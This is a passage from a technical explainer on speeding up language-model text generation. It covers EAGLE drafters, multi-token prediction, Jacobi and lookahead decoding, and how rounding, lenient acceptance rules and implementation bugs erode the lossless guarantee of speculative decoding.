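
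Drafts become less reliable after the first token, because the drafter must then work from its own predicted features. With the same target and greedy decoding, the acceptance rate on MT-bench, a set of conversation prompts, was 0.75 for the first token, 0.69 for the second and about 0.64 for later ones. Here too, checking a tree instead of a single draft raised the average for Vicuna 7B from 3.2 to 3.9 tokens per pass. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, became only 1.5 times as fast, partly because checking several tokens required reading the weights of more experts.

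EAGLE-2 (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same drafter and changes only the tree, adapting its shape to the context. After "10+2", several continuations are plausible. After "10+2=", the digit "1" is almost certain, so a second candidate would be wasted. The paper found that the drafter's own probabilities predict acceptance well. The target accepted about 4% of the tokens the drafter rated below 0.05 and about 98% of those it rated above 0.95.

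The program can therefore estimate the chance of reaching any token in the tree by multiplying the drafter's probabilities along its branch. It extends the most promising branches at each level, then sends the target only the highest-ranked of all the drafted tokens. For 7-billion-parameter models, it extended ten branches per level to a depth of six and submitted 60 tokens. This was 20–40% faster than EAGLE and required no further training.

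Training EAGLE on more data improved it only slightly. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EAGLE-3*, attributed this to the requirement that the drafter reproduce the target's features as well as predict tokens. Dropping the requirement made the first drafted token more accurate but the second much worse, because the drafter's output no longer resembled the features it had been trained to take as input. EAGLE-3 therefore runs the drafter for several steps during training and feeds its own outputs back to it, as happens during generation.

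This change also let the drafter use inputs other than the target's last layer. That layer is specialised for predicting the next token, but the drafter has to predict the one after it. EAGLE-3 therefore combines activations from a low, a middle and a high layer of the target. For Llama 3.1 8B on MT-bench, EAGLE-2 was 3.16 times as fast as ordinary decoding. Removing the feature requirement raised this to 3.82 times, and also combining layers raised it to 4.40.

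Li and colleagues compared the methods on the same target, Vicuna 13B, with greedy decoding and averaged the results over five tasks. The target is old, and all but the last row are historical results, but the comparison shows how much the drafter matters:

| Drafter | Speed-up | Tokens per target pass |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model, 68 million parameters | 1.92 | 2.24 |
| Medusa (2024) | 2.12 | 2.51 |
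| EAGLE (2024) | 3.05 | 3.96 |
| EAGLE-2 (2024) | 4.22 | 4.83 |
| EAGLE-3 (2025) | 5.51 | 6.62 |

The baseline in these tests was Hugging Face's general-purpose software, which is much slower than a production server. SGLang's developers ran Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 and measured 158 tokens per second without drafting and 373 with EAGLE-3, a speed-up of 2.4 times, compared with 4.4 times over the Hugging Face baseline for the same model and prompts. With 64 concurrent requests and a single three-token draft instead of a tree, EAGLE-3 still increased total throughput by 38%, while the original EAGLE gave no gain.

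### Multi-token prediction heads

Medusa and EAGLE add a drafter to a finished model. Developers can also train the extra heads together with the model from the start, a technique called multi-token prediction. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next n tokens at every position. A shared network, the trunk, processes the text, and n heads, each a Transformer layer, read its output in parallel. The loss is the sum of the heads' losses:

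$$L_n = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

The first head alone works as an ordinary left-to-right model. The others can be discarded after training or used for drafting. When a 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict four tokens used them for drafting, it accepted an average of 2.5 out of 3 drafted tokens on code. Greedy decoding was 3.0 times as fast on code and 2.7 times as fast on ordinary text. Gloeckle's team found these heads much more accurate than heads added to a finished model by fine-tuning.

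The parallel heads have the same blind spot as Medusa's, since none of them knows what the others have predicted. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, removed it by linking the heads in a chain. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the input to module k at position i is

$$h'^{\,k}_i = M_k\left[\text{Norm}(h^{k-1}_i);\ \text{Norm}(\text{Emb}(t_{i+k}))\right].$$

The first module takes the main model's hidden state at position i, rescales it, and joins it to the embedding of the next token. A matrix compresses the pair to the original size, and one Transformer layer processes the result. The main model's output head then predicts the token two places ahead. A second module would use the first module's output and the following token to predict three places ahead. These input tokens come from the training text during training, while during drafting the first module receives the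 main model's latest token and later modules receive the drafts. DeepSeek's report compares this chain to EAGLE's, but says its main purpose is to improve the main model's training.

DeepSeek-V3 has one multi-token prediction module. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that 80–90% of the module's drafted tokens are accepted in practice and that it makes generation 1.8 times as fast. With one drafted token per round, that acceptance rate yields an average of 1.8 to 1.9 tokens per pass, so drafting and checking reduce the speedup only slightly.

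### Drafters in current models

DeepSeek's design has spread to several other Chinese models. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo, Zhipu's GLM, Meituan's LongCat and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next among the models that use it. These drafters come from the same training run as the main model, so a user doesn't have to find or train a separate drafter.

Servers often run a single module several times in a row to get longer drafts. But DeepSeek-V3's module was trained to predict only one extra token from the main model's hidden states, so it is less reliable when it has to continue from its own output. EAGLE-3 addressed this problem by feeding the drafter its own outputs. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an open-weight model that Zhipu released that February, describes a similar remedy. Zhipu trained three prediction layers that share the same weights, so the drafter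 learned to predict further ahead without taking up more memory. With four drafting steps on Zhipu's private prompts, GLM-5 averaged an accepted length of 2.76 tokens, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Google uses the term "multi-token prediction" for something closer to a separate small model. In May 2026, a few weeks after releasing the Gemma 4 models, it published drafters for them. Google's *Gemma 4 Multi-Token Prediction (MTP) using Hugging Face Transformers* describes the drafters as a new series of autoregressive models that generate several tokens in the time the target needs for one. They may still depend partly on the target. Particle.news' *Google Releases Multi‑Token Prediction Drafters for Gemma 4* reports that they reuse the target's activations and share its stored keys and values, which would make them similar to EAGLE.

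In *Accelerating Gemma 4*, Google promises no loss of quality or reasoning and speed-ups of up to 3 times, which is a best case rather than an average. The quality claim is plausible because the Gemma 4 weights were already public when the drafters appeared, and the target still checks every draft. *LibraSpec* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemma 4's method among those that adjust draft length during generation, using signals such as the drafter's confidence and how many recent drafts the target accepted.

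Looped Transformers can do without a trained drafter. They run the same layers over their hidden states many times before predicting a token. *LOOPSPEC* (Cho, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies the output head after an early loop and uses the result as a draft. In a model with 32 loops, the most likely token after the first loop matched the final choice more than 86% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and more than 99% of the time after eight loops.

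The program starts computing the next token from the early draft while it finishes the remaining loops for the current one. If the final result contradicts the draft, the program discards the work that depended on the draft. Cho's team added a second candidate from a later loop, tested it against the replacement distribution as tree drafting does, and measured speed-ups of up to 6.8 times. These are relative to the looped model's ordinary decoding, which is slower than that of a standard Transformer with the same number of parameters.

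### When training changes the target

Medusa-1, EAGLE and other methods that train a drafter on a frozen target leave the reference model unchanged.

Medusa-2 trains the target's weights together with the heads. This made the heads more accurate and raised the speed-up for Vicuna 7B from 2.18 to 2.83 times, but it also produced a different model. In the first attempt at joint training, the average MT-bench score, with GPT-4 as judge, fell from the original model's 6.17 out of 10 to 5.93. It rose to 6.18 after Cai and colleagues trained the heads alone first, used a lower learning rate for the target's weights, and kept the ordinary next-token loss as part of the objective.

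A matching score doesn't make the two models' distributions equal, however. Preserving the original model was harder when Cai's team lacked its training data and used text that the model had written itself. Fine-tuning on this text lowered quality even without any Medusa heads. They had to train the new version to match the original's full probabilities at each position, which keeps the two models close but not identical. An exact acceptance rule applied to Medusa-2 is lossless relative to the tuned model. (For sampling, Medusa also offers a looser rule, which changes the distribution further.)

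Multi-token prediction during pretraining has a larger effect, because the extra losses shape the trunk from the start. Gloeckle and colleagues compared models of the same size trained on the same data. At 13 billion parameters, the multi-token model solved 12% more problems than the ordinary next-token model on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, but the smallest models did worse with multi-token prediction than without it.

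The benefit also depended on the task and the amount of training. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of code, predicting four tokens raised the MBPP score from 40.7% to 43.1% but left the HumanEval score unchanged. In models of the same size trained on ordinary text, predicting several tokens improved summaries, but the four-token version did slightly worse on multiple-choice tests and worse on GSM8K. Removing the extra heads doesn't undo these effects, because the trunk keeps its learned weights.

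For a model such as DeepSeek-V3, the finished main model is the reference, because there is no earlier version to preserve. Drafting with its multi-token prediction module is lossless relative to that model. Whether the extra training loss was worthwhile is a separate question. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the modules add training time, which DeepSeek's comparison of models with and without them does not account for.

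Other auxiliary losses have similar side effects. In *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same number of tokens with and without an added diffusion loss, then tested both versions generating text left to right. With the added loss, the average over ten benchmarks barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.6%, but the instruction-following score fell by 3 points and the C++ programming score rose by 4.

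Outputting the heads' predictions without checking them would be even faster, but the text would no longer follow the target's distribution. Heads that predict in parallel could produce combinations such as "San York". DeepSeek's chained module avoids this error, but the target accepts only 80–90% of its tokens. If every second token came from the module unchecked, a 7,000-token reasoning trace would, at that rate, contain 350 to 700 tokens that the target would have rejected, and the text after each one would build on it.

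## Jacobi and lookahead decoding

Unlike Medusa, EAGLE and multi-token prediction, Jacobi decoding needs no extra trained weights. It fills the next several positions with guessed tokens, has the target model recompute them all at once, and repeats this until the tokens stop changing. With greedy decoding, the result is exactly the text the model would have written one token at a time.

### Greedy decoding as a system of equations

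Greedy decoding of n tokens after a prompt x amounts to finding the tokens y₁, …, yₙ that satisfy n equations:

$$y_i = \arg\max_v\ p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

Each token must be the most likely one given those before it. Ordinary decoding solves the equations from first to last, with one forward pass for each. Jacobi iteration, a classical numerical method for systems of equations, works on all of them together:

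1. Fill all n positions with a guess, such as random tokens.
2. Run the model once on the prompt and the guess. Each position can use only the tokens before it, so this pass gives the most likely token at every position, assuming that the earlier guesses are right.
3. Replace all n tokens with the results and go back to step 2, until a pass changes nothing.

If the superscript counts passes, the update is

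$$y_i^{(k+1)} = \arg\max_v\ p(v \mid x, y_1^{(k)}, \dots, y_{i-1}^{(k)}).$$

A proof by induction shows that this reaches the greedy text in at most n passes. The first equation depends only on the prompt, so the first pass makes y₁ correct whatever the initial guess was. Suppose the first k tokens are correct after pass k. Pass k + 1 then computes each of the first k + 1 tokens from a correct context, so all of them are correct. Each pass therefore extends the correct beginning by at least one token until all n are correct.

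Stopping as soon as a pass changes nothing is also safe. Every token is then the most likely one given the tokens before it, so all n equations hold. If the program breaks ties in a fixed way, the equations have only one solution, because the first determines y₁, the second then determines y₂, and so on.

Suppose the prompt is "Once upon" and the greedy continuation is "a time there was". Starting from four arbitrary words, the passes might go like this:

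| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Tokens known to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | one | blue | of | seven | 0 |
| After pass 1 | a | day | sky | the | 1 |
| After pass 2 | a | time | there | is | 2 |
| After pass 3 | a | time | there | was | 4 |

In pass 1, the model predicts "day" because the guess before it is "one". Pass 2 replaces "day" with "time". It also predicts "there" from the outdated context "a day", but the word happens to be correct. Pass 3 confirms "there" and computes the last token from a correct context, so three passes produce four tokens.

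The last column shows how Jacobi decoding relates to speculative decoding. Each pass checks the previous pass's output as if it were a draft, keeps the longest run of matching tokens, and adds one more token. The target model generates its own drafts, producing each new one while checking the previous one.

The program generates longer texts in blocks. As *CLLMs* (2024) describes, it can store the keys and values of confirmed tokens instead of recomputing them, so the unfinished part of a block shrinks with every pass.

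### Why plain Jacobi decoding gains little on text

The proof guarantees one correct token per pass, the same as ordinary decoding. Any gain depends on tokens that turn out right despite a wrong context, like "there" in the example. Santilli and colleagues applied the method to machine translation in 2023, but general language models rarely produce such tokens. *Fast and Accurate Causal Parallel Decoding using Jacobi Forcing* (Hu, Kou and colleagues, 2025) reports only 1.01 to 1.05 tokens per pass for two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on programming and mathematics problems. Generation ran at 0.97 to 1.02 times the ordinary speed.

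Fu, Bailis and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Sequential Dependency of LLM Inference Using Lookahead Decoding*, observed that Jacobi decoding performs poorly because the model often produces the right words in the wrong positions, and because later passes often overwrite words already in the right place. *Make Some Noise* (2024) attributes the poor results to training, since ordinary language models learn to continue clean text and get no practice at predicting the next word when some of the preceding words are random.

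### Lookahead decoding

Misplaced phrases can still be useful later. Reading the table above diagonally from the initial guess gives "one", then "day" from pass 1, "there" from pass 2 and "was" from pass 3. The model predicted each word after "one" from a context ending in the previous word, so "one day there was" is a plausible phrase. It doesn't fit here, but the model might write it later in the story.

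Lookahead decoding, a method from Fu and colleagues, collects such phrases and uses them as drafts. Every forward pass does two jobs. The lookahead part runs a modified Jacobi iteration over the next W positions. It keeps the guesses from the last N − 1 passes, so the model can predict each new token from a diagonal across them instead of only from the latest guesses. Each pass yields a new sequence of N tokens at each of the W positions, and the program adds these sequences to a pool.

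The verification part searches the pool for sequences that begin with the last token of the text so far. It sends up to G of their continuations to the target model and keeps the longest run that greedy decoding would have produced. Each pass adds between 1 and N tokens. An attention mask prevents the two parts from attending to each other's tokens, so discarded guesses can't affect verification.

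Fu's team tested the method on LLaMA 2 and CodeLlama, two Meta model families from 2023, mostly on A100 chips with one request at a time. The method was 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast as Hugging Face's greedy decoding. The gains were largest for code, which is more repetitive than conversation. With eight chips, each holding a complete copy of the model, code completion was up to 4 times as fast as with ordinary decoding.

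On the MT-bench conversation prompts, using 15 lookahead positions and up to 15 candidate phrases made the 7-billion-parameter chatbot 1.78 times as fast. With 30 positions and a single candidate, the speed-up was 1.61 times. With a single position and up to 30 candidates, it was only 1.04 times, because the pool held few phrases. Prompt lookup, a simpler technique that copies phrases from the prompt, gave a speed-up of 1.44 times. The best result, 1.88 times, came from combining the 15-position version with phrases from the prompt.

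These gains require a lot of arithmetic. The recommended settings for a 7-billion-parameter model process about 120 tokens in every pass, and the best configuration added only about two of them to the text. Fu and colleagues found that each time the number of passes is reduced by a further fixed amount, the arithmetic per pass must be multiplied. The method therefore suits a chip with idle arithmetic units, and Fu and colleagues warn that it may slow down a server with large batches. On the RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with less computing power, the gain on MT-bench was about 30%.

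Fu's team checked lookahead decoding's greedy output on 160 conversation turns. With 32-bit numbers, it matched ordinary greedy decoding every time. With 16-bit numbers, 35 to 44 of its answers differed from the 32-bit output, but so did 35 to 42 answers from ordinary greedy decoding with 16-bit numbers, which suggests that rounding caused the differences.

Trained drafters have since become faster, and recent work applies Jacobi iteration to them instead of the target model. *XPress* (2026) refines a diffusion model's drafts in parallel, and *JetSpec++* (2026) trains its drafter on partly converged blocks as well as random ones.

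### Random sampling

The convergence proof assumes that each equation has one definite answer. With random sampling, recomputing a token from a correct context can give a different token. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two independent draws agree only 46% of the time, so the guesses may keep changing indefinitely.

Redrawing this token until two draws in a row matched would also distort the output. The program would output the first candidate 74% of the time instead of 60%, because a more probable token is more likely to be drawn twice in a row.

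One solution is to fix the random numbers in advance, as in the drafter-invariant method of Daliri and colleagues. Each token is then a deterministic function of the tokens before it, so the induction proof applies again. The iteration converges to the text that ordinary sampling would produce with the same random numbers.

For lookahead decoding, Fu and colleagues used an acceptance test instead. Storing the full probability distribution for every phrase in the pool would take too much memory, so the lookahead part always picks the most likely token. The acceptance rule also works for guesses without probabilities, and the program tests several guesses in turn, as in tree drafting. With the probabilities above, the second candidate passes 30% of the time, and trying the first one after a rejection raises the chance of accepting either to 0.3 + 0.7 × (0.6/0.7) = 90%. On two sets of news articles,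 lookahead decoding let the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 chatbot write summaries about 1.5 times as fast with sampling and 1.6 times as fast with greedy decoding.

Speculative Jacobi decoding builds the test into the iteration. Teng, Shi and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Accelerating Auto-regressive Text-to-Image Generation with Training-free Speculative Jacobi Decoding* for models that generate an image as a sequence of tokens, from the top left to the bottom right. These models need randomness because greedy decoding makes their pictures monotonous or even incomprehensible.

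The program keeps the tokens from the previous pass and the distributions it drew them from. The old distributions serve as the drafter's q, and the new pass supplies p. The program applies the usual acceptance rule up to the first rejection and replaces the rejected token. It then redraws all later tokens from the new distributions and uses them as drafts for the next pass.

The proof for speculative decoding covers this case because it allows q to come from anywhere, including the target model itself run on an outdated context. However, the program must finalise only the tokens up to the first rejection. Every later token depends on the rejected one, so the program must test it again with the corrected context.

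Teng's team tested the method on Lumina-mGPT, a 7-billion-parameter image model that uses about 2,300 tokens for a 768 × 768-pixel image. On an A100, generating an image took 87 seconds with ordinary decoding, 85 with plain Jacobi decoding and 43 with the acceptance test.

*SJD-PAC* (Kang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the passes still add only one token. *Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation* (Kook and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to the redrawing of later tokens. Image models often assign similar probabilities to hundreds of tokens. If a thousand tokens are equally likely, an independent redraw picks the same one only 0.1% of the time, even when the distribution hasn't changed. On average, about 60 of the 64 tokens in the window changed from one pass to the next, so the context never stabilized.

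They fix this by applying the acceptance rule to the later tokens too, before using them as drafts. A token then always stays in place if its distribution hasn't changed, and usually does if the change is small. Each draft still follows the model's current distribution, so the final test remains exact. So and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 4.2 times for images and 13.6 times for video. Kang and colleagues use the same rule and add several alternative tokens after each rejection, which made Lumina-mGPT 3.8 times as fast.

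Text may not benefit as much. Kang's team had Lumina-mGPT generate both images and stories, hid one earlier token from it and measured how much the distribution of the current token changed. The effect quickly approached zero with distance in images, but distant tokens still mattered in text. A wrong word early in a block therefore spoils more of the later guesses than a wrong image patch does.

### Training a model to converge faster

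If ordinary models do badly because they have never seen half-wrong text, developers can train them on it. *CLLMs* introduced this approach under the name of consistency training. The developers first run Jacobi decoding on many prompts and save the unfinished blocks along the way. Then they train the model to make the same predictions from an unfinished block y as from the finished block y*:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{i-1})\ \|\ p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\big).$$

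D_KL measures how far the second distribution is from the first. Training holds the first distribution fixed in each step. A second term, the ordinary next-token loss, is necessary to preserve text quality. *CEED-VLA* (2025) applies similar training to models that control robots.

Predicting a token after a long run of wrong ones is hard to learn, so the gains stop growing as blocks get longer. Jacobi forcing, a method by Hu and colleagues, makes the task easier at first. It divides the text into blocks of 16 tokens. The share of wrong tokens increases from one block to the next and resets to zero after every 16 blocks, so the model always has some clean text nearby. A second round of training uses blocks of 32 tokens that the retrained model produced.

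Hu's team compared both kinds of training with plain Jacobi decoding of the original Qwen2.5 models, always with greedy decoding. Each cell gives the tokens per pass, followed by the share of problems solved:

| Problems | Original model | Consistency training | Jacobi forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.03; 87.8% | 2.68; 87.8% | 4.01; 83.5% |
| MBPP (programming) | 1.01; 74.3% | 2.10; 71.4% | 2.74; 70.4% |
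| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.05; 92.4% | 2.25; 92.2% | 3.72; 91.4% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 1.02; 77.0% | 2.23; 77.2% | 3.82; 77.4% |

Jacobi forcing made generation 2.6 to 3.9 times as fast on an A100. Retraining changes the equations that the iteration solves, so the retrained model converges to its own greedy text, which can differ from the original model's. On HumanEval, it solved seven fewer of the 164 problems than the original. The unchanged score after consistency training doesn't show that the model still generates the same text as before.

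Hu and colleagues describe two further refinements as lossless. One reuses phrases from earlier passes, much as lookahead decoding does, and the other starts on the next block before the current one has converged. Both are lossless relative to the retrained model. To reproduce the original Qwen model's text, that model would have to check every token, and the retrained model would then be a drafter as large as its target.

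### The resemblance to diffusion

Jacobi decoding works much like generation with a diffusion language model. Both can start with a block of random tokens, update all positions together, and change a token several times before it settles. Jacobi forcing also trains on partly wrong blocks, as diffusion training does.

Unlike a diffusion model, Jacobi decoding converges to a text that the left-to-right model and the prompt completely determine. Information flows only from left to right, so once "a" is in place after "Once upon", no later word can change it. A better initial guess or a different number of passes changes only the decoding time. In a diffusion model, later words can influence earlier ones, and the output generally depends on how many denoising steps the model takes and which tokens it settles first.

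Jacobi decoding keeps this property only if it runs until the tokens are confirmed. A program that stopped after two passes in the example would output "a time there is", which isn't the model's greedy text.

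## Where the lossless guarantee ends

The proofs that speculative and Jacobi decoding are lossless assume exact arithmetic, the exact acceptance rule and a bug-free implementation. But chips round their results, some systems loosen the rule to gain speed, and several published implementations have had serious bugs. The proofs also cover only the text, not how fast it is generated.

### Rounding and near-ties

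A chip rounds as it adds, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4 in turn. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that kernels, the routines that compute a forward pass, split up their sums differently depending on how many tokens they process together. The result for one token can therefore change with the number of tokens processed alongside it, even though a kernel returns the same result whenever its whole input is the same.

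Speculative decoding changes how many tokens the model scores at once. Chordiya measured the effect of such a change on a laptop, without any drafting. Scoring the last tokens of the same context in a group of five instead of one at a time shifted the model's raw scores by up to about 0.1. At some positions, the probabilities of the two leading tokens were only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points apart. If those probabilities are 0.400 and 0.395, a change of 0.013 in the difference between the raw scores is enough to swap the two tokens' ranks. The swap changes the output of greedy decoding, but under sampling it only alters the odds slightly.

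In *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026) measured how often this happens with Orthrus, which adds a parallel drafter to the frozen weights of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and uses the original model to check the drafts. On 1,190 prompts, with greedy decoding and at most 128 new tokens, 45% of the texts matched ordinary decoding exactly in BF16, the 16-bit format most common for language models. The share rose to 87% in FP16, which also has 16 bits but uses more of them for precision, and to 100% with 32-bit numbers.

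In BF16, 88% of English grammar corrections still matched, but only 12% of stories did. Stories have more near-ties because many next words are equally good. In one grammar correction that diverged, the original model wrote that fluoride may "create" damage, while Orthrus wrote "cause". Scores on mathematics, programming and instruction-following tests showed no consistent loss. Koziev and colleagues did not test reasoning traces, which are much longer, so an early change can affect more text.

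### Drafting and ordinary variation

Greedy output also varies on servers that don't use drafting. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems under several serving configurations. The model's outputs differed across configurations on more than 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit precision. The main cause is how many other requests share the batch, which a user can't control. This variation matters beyond drafting because benchmarks, regression tests and distillation all rely on greedy decoding being repeatable, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out.

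Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding*, separated the two effects. They ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 in vLLM on 80 conversation prompts, with a 0.6-billion-parameter drafter proposing three tokens per round. The table gives the number of texts that exactly matched ordinary greedy decoding of one request at a time:

| Chip and batch-invariant setting | Batching only | Drafting only | Both |
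|---|---|---|---|
| H100, on | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| H100, off | 66 | 80 | 62 |
| A100, on | 62 | 58 | 56 |
| A100, off | 58 | 61 | 63 |

On the H100 with standard kernels, batching alone changed 14 texts and drafting alone changed none. On the A100, 17 to 24 texts changed in every case, so drafting added little to the variation from batching. Someone who compares a drafted text from a busy server with an undrafted one from an idle server would wrongly blame the drafter for most of the differences.

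Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of how many tokens they process. They removed all the differences on the H100 but had no clear effect on the A100. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers with standard vLLM, but one with its batch-invariant kernels. The batch-invariant kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds on a test that took 26 with standard kernels. SGLang has since gained a deterministic mode based on the same work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

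### Lenient acceptance

Rounding errors have no reason to favour the drafter. Lenient acceptance does so deliberately, because keeping more drafts makes generation faster. Leviathan and colleagues described a lenience parameter l between 0 and 1 that shrinks the drafter's probability in the acceptance test, so the program keeps a drafted token x with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x)}{l \times q(x)}\right).$$

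In the earlier example, the target distribution is p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the drafter's is q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). With l = 0.8, the program keeps a drafted B 75% of the time instead of 60%. If replacements still come from the positive part of p − q, the overall acceptance rate rises from 80% to 87.5% and the output distribution becomes (0.525, 0.375, 0.1). No token can become more than 1/l times as likely as under the target, or 1.25 times in this example.

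Medusa's looser rule, typical acceptance, ignores the drafter's probabilities. It keeps any token that the target considers plausible enough:

$$p(x) > \min\left(\epsilon,\ \delta\, e^{-H(p)}\right).$$

H(p) is the entropy of the target's distribution, which measures its uncertainty, and the developer chooses the thresholds ε and δ. The bar is lower when the target is more uncertain. With ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.3, the bar in the example is 0.09, so A, B and C all pass. If the drafter always proposed B, B would always appear in the text, although the target would produce it only 30% of the time. The rule rejects tokens that have very low probability under the target, but among the rest, the drafter's proposal determines which token appears.

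How much speed can a given departure from the target buy? Zorel, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Diffusion Is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs*, answered this for a single token. Suppose a developer replaces the target distribution p with a relaxed version r and applies the usual acceptance rule to r. The output then follows r, and the acceptance rate is 1 − TV(r, q), where TV is the total variation distance. The developer allows r to be at most e away from p. The best choice is a mixture of the target and draft distributions,

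$$r = (1 - \lambda)\,p + \lambda\,q, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e}{\text{TV}(p, q)},$$

and it raises the acceptance rate by exactly e, as long as e is no larger than TV(p, q).

By the triangle inequality, TV(p, q) is at most TV(p, r) + TV(r, q). Since TV(p, r) is at most e, TV(r, q) is at least TV(p, q) − e, so no relaxed target r can raise acceptance by more than e. The mixture reaches this limit because it lies on the straight line between p and q, at distance e from p.

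In the example, TV(p, q) is 0.2. A budget of 0.05 gives λ = 0.25, a relaxed target of (0.55, 0.35, 0.1) and an acceptance rate of 0.85 instead of 0.80. With four drafted tokens per round, the average rises from 3.36 to 3.71 tokens, or about 10%. Other relaxed targets can do equally well, provided each token's probability lies between p and q. Leviathan's rule with l = 0.8 also reaches the limit here, since it moves the output by 0.075 and raises acceptance by the same amount.

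The theorem requires the developer to fix the relaxed target before seeing the draft. Hao and Mou's Cactus rule, which Zorel and colleagues also tested, instead raises the probability of whichever token the drafter proposed, within a limit on divergence from the target.

### Why small departures add up

A budget of 0.05 per token can allow a much larger difference over a whole text, and Zorel's team warns that the result does not extend simply to several tokens. Suppose a text involves 1,000 independent choices between two options, and the target picks the first option 60% of the time while the relaxed version picks it 55% of the time. The target will pick it about 600 times and the relaxed version about 550 times, each with a standard deviation of about 16. With that count, a reader could correctly identify which version wrote the text in about 95% of cases. The total variation distance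 between the two distributions over whole texts is about 0.89, out of a maximum of 1.

Even a small per-token budget can't rule out a large change over a long output. If each token's distribution may differ by up to e, whatever came before it, the distance over n tokens can be as large as 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.001 and a 7,000-token reasoning trace, this is 0.999. The real distance may be far smaller, and many of the differences may be harmless, such as "create" instead of "cause".

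The budget also treats all tokens alike, although some matter much more than others. Suppose the target would begin its answer with a certain wrong word only once in 1,000 times and the drafter would do so a quarter of the time. A mixture with a budget of 0.05 raises the probability of this word from 0.1% to 5.1%, a 51-fold increase. Leviathan's rule with l = 0.8 would allow at most 0.125%. Two lenient systems with the same average acceptance rate can therefore carry different risks, and a developer worried about rare errors has reason to limit the ratio of the probabilities as well as their difference. (Ratios also compound over a long text.)

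### Mistakes in the program

The acceptance rule depends on the rest of the software passing it the right numbers. vLLM maintainer Woosuk Kwon (2025) reported in *Always use argmax for sampling draft tokens* that, in April 2025, vLLM drew draft tokens at random when the temperature was above zero but ignored their probabilities in the acceptance test.

Ignoring the drafter's probabilities would be harmless if the program treated every draft as a guess without probabilities, as lookahead decoding does. But if it kept drafts with probability p(x), as it would for such a guess, and drew replacements from the positive part of p − q, it would be mixing two procedures, and the output distribution in the example would be (0.84, 0.15, 0.01). Kwon reported the behaviour as a bug and fixed it by having the drafter always propose its most likely token. At a temperature of 0.7, this cut the average accepted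 length from 3.25 to 2.89 tokens, and Kwon called the change a "band-aid solution".

Sampling settings can also break the guarantee. According to a comment in an older version of vLLM's rejection sampler, top-k and similar filters worked for bonus tokens but not for drafted ones. If the filter keeps only the two most likely tokens, the reference in the example would never produce C, but an unfiltered drafted position would still produce it 10% of the time. In a GitHub discussion of a change by LiuXiaoxuanPKU, vLLM's developers debated whether this was a fundamental limitation. One of them pointed to Leviathan and colleagues' solution of applying the filter before the acceptance test.

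Batching also makes it harder to keep decoding lossless, because requests in the same batch accept different numbers of draft tokens. The program has to track each request's length separately and remove the stored keys and values of rejected tokens. Zhang, Dey and colleagues found that two published research programs, BSP and DSD, failed to do this correctly. BSP continued "The weather today is" with a string of "not"s, and DSD produced markers for unknown characters. DSD also took its bonus tokens from the drafter instead of the target. Across three pairs of models, at most 3.5% of either program's texts matched ordinary decoding. Competitive speeds had been reported for both programs, and ROUGE, a score based on word overlap, can miss such errors.

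Some newer models compress the earlier text into a running state instead of storing keys and values for every token in every layer. When the program rejects a token, this state already includes it, so the server must restore a copy saved before that token was processed. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, found that SGLang's code for drafting from repeated phrases did not update the state after a check. The two Qwen3.6 models they tried became incoherent within a few words, and adding the missing update fixed the problem.

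### Unequal speed and visible timing

A lossless system gives every user the target model's text, but some users wait longer for it. Sandler, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding*, paired a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 drafter with a 3-billion-parameter target on school mathematics problems in several languages. Average acceptance rates differed by 13% between the fastest and slowest languages. Japanese had the slowest generation and the lowest accuracy.

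They traced the gap to the drafter's knowledge of each language. Let r_p and r_q be the average total variation distances of the target and the drafter from the true distribution of text in a language. If the target fits at least as well as the drafter, the average acceptance rate a satisfies

$$|a - (1 - r_q)| \leq r_p.$$

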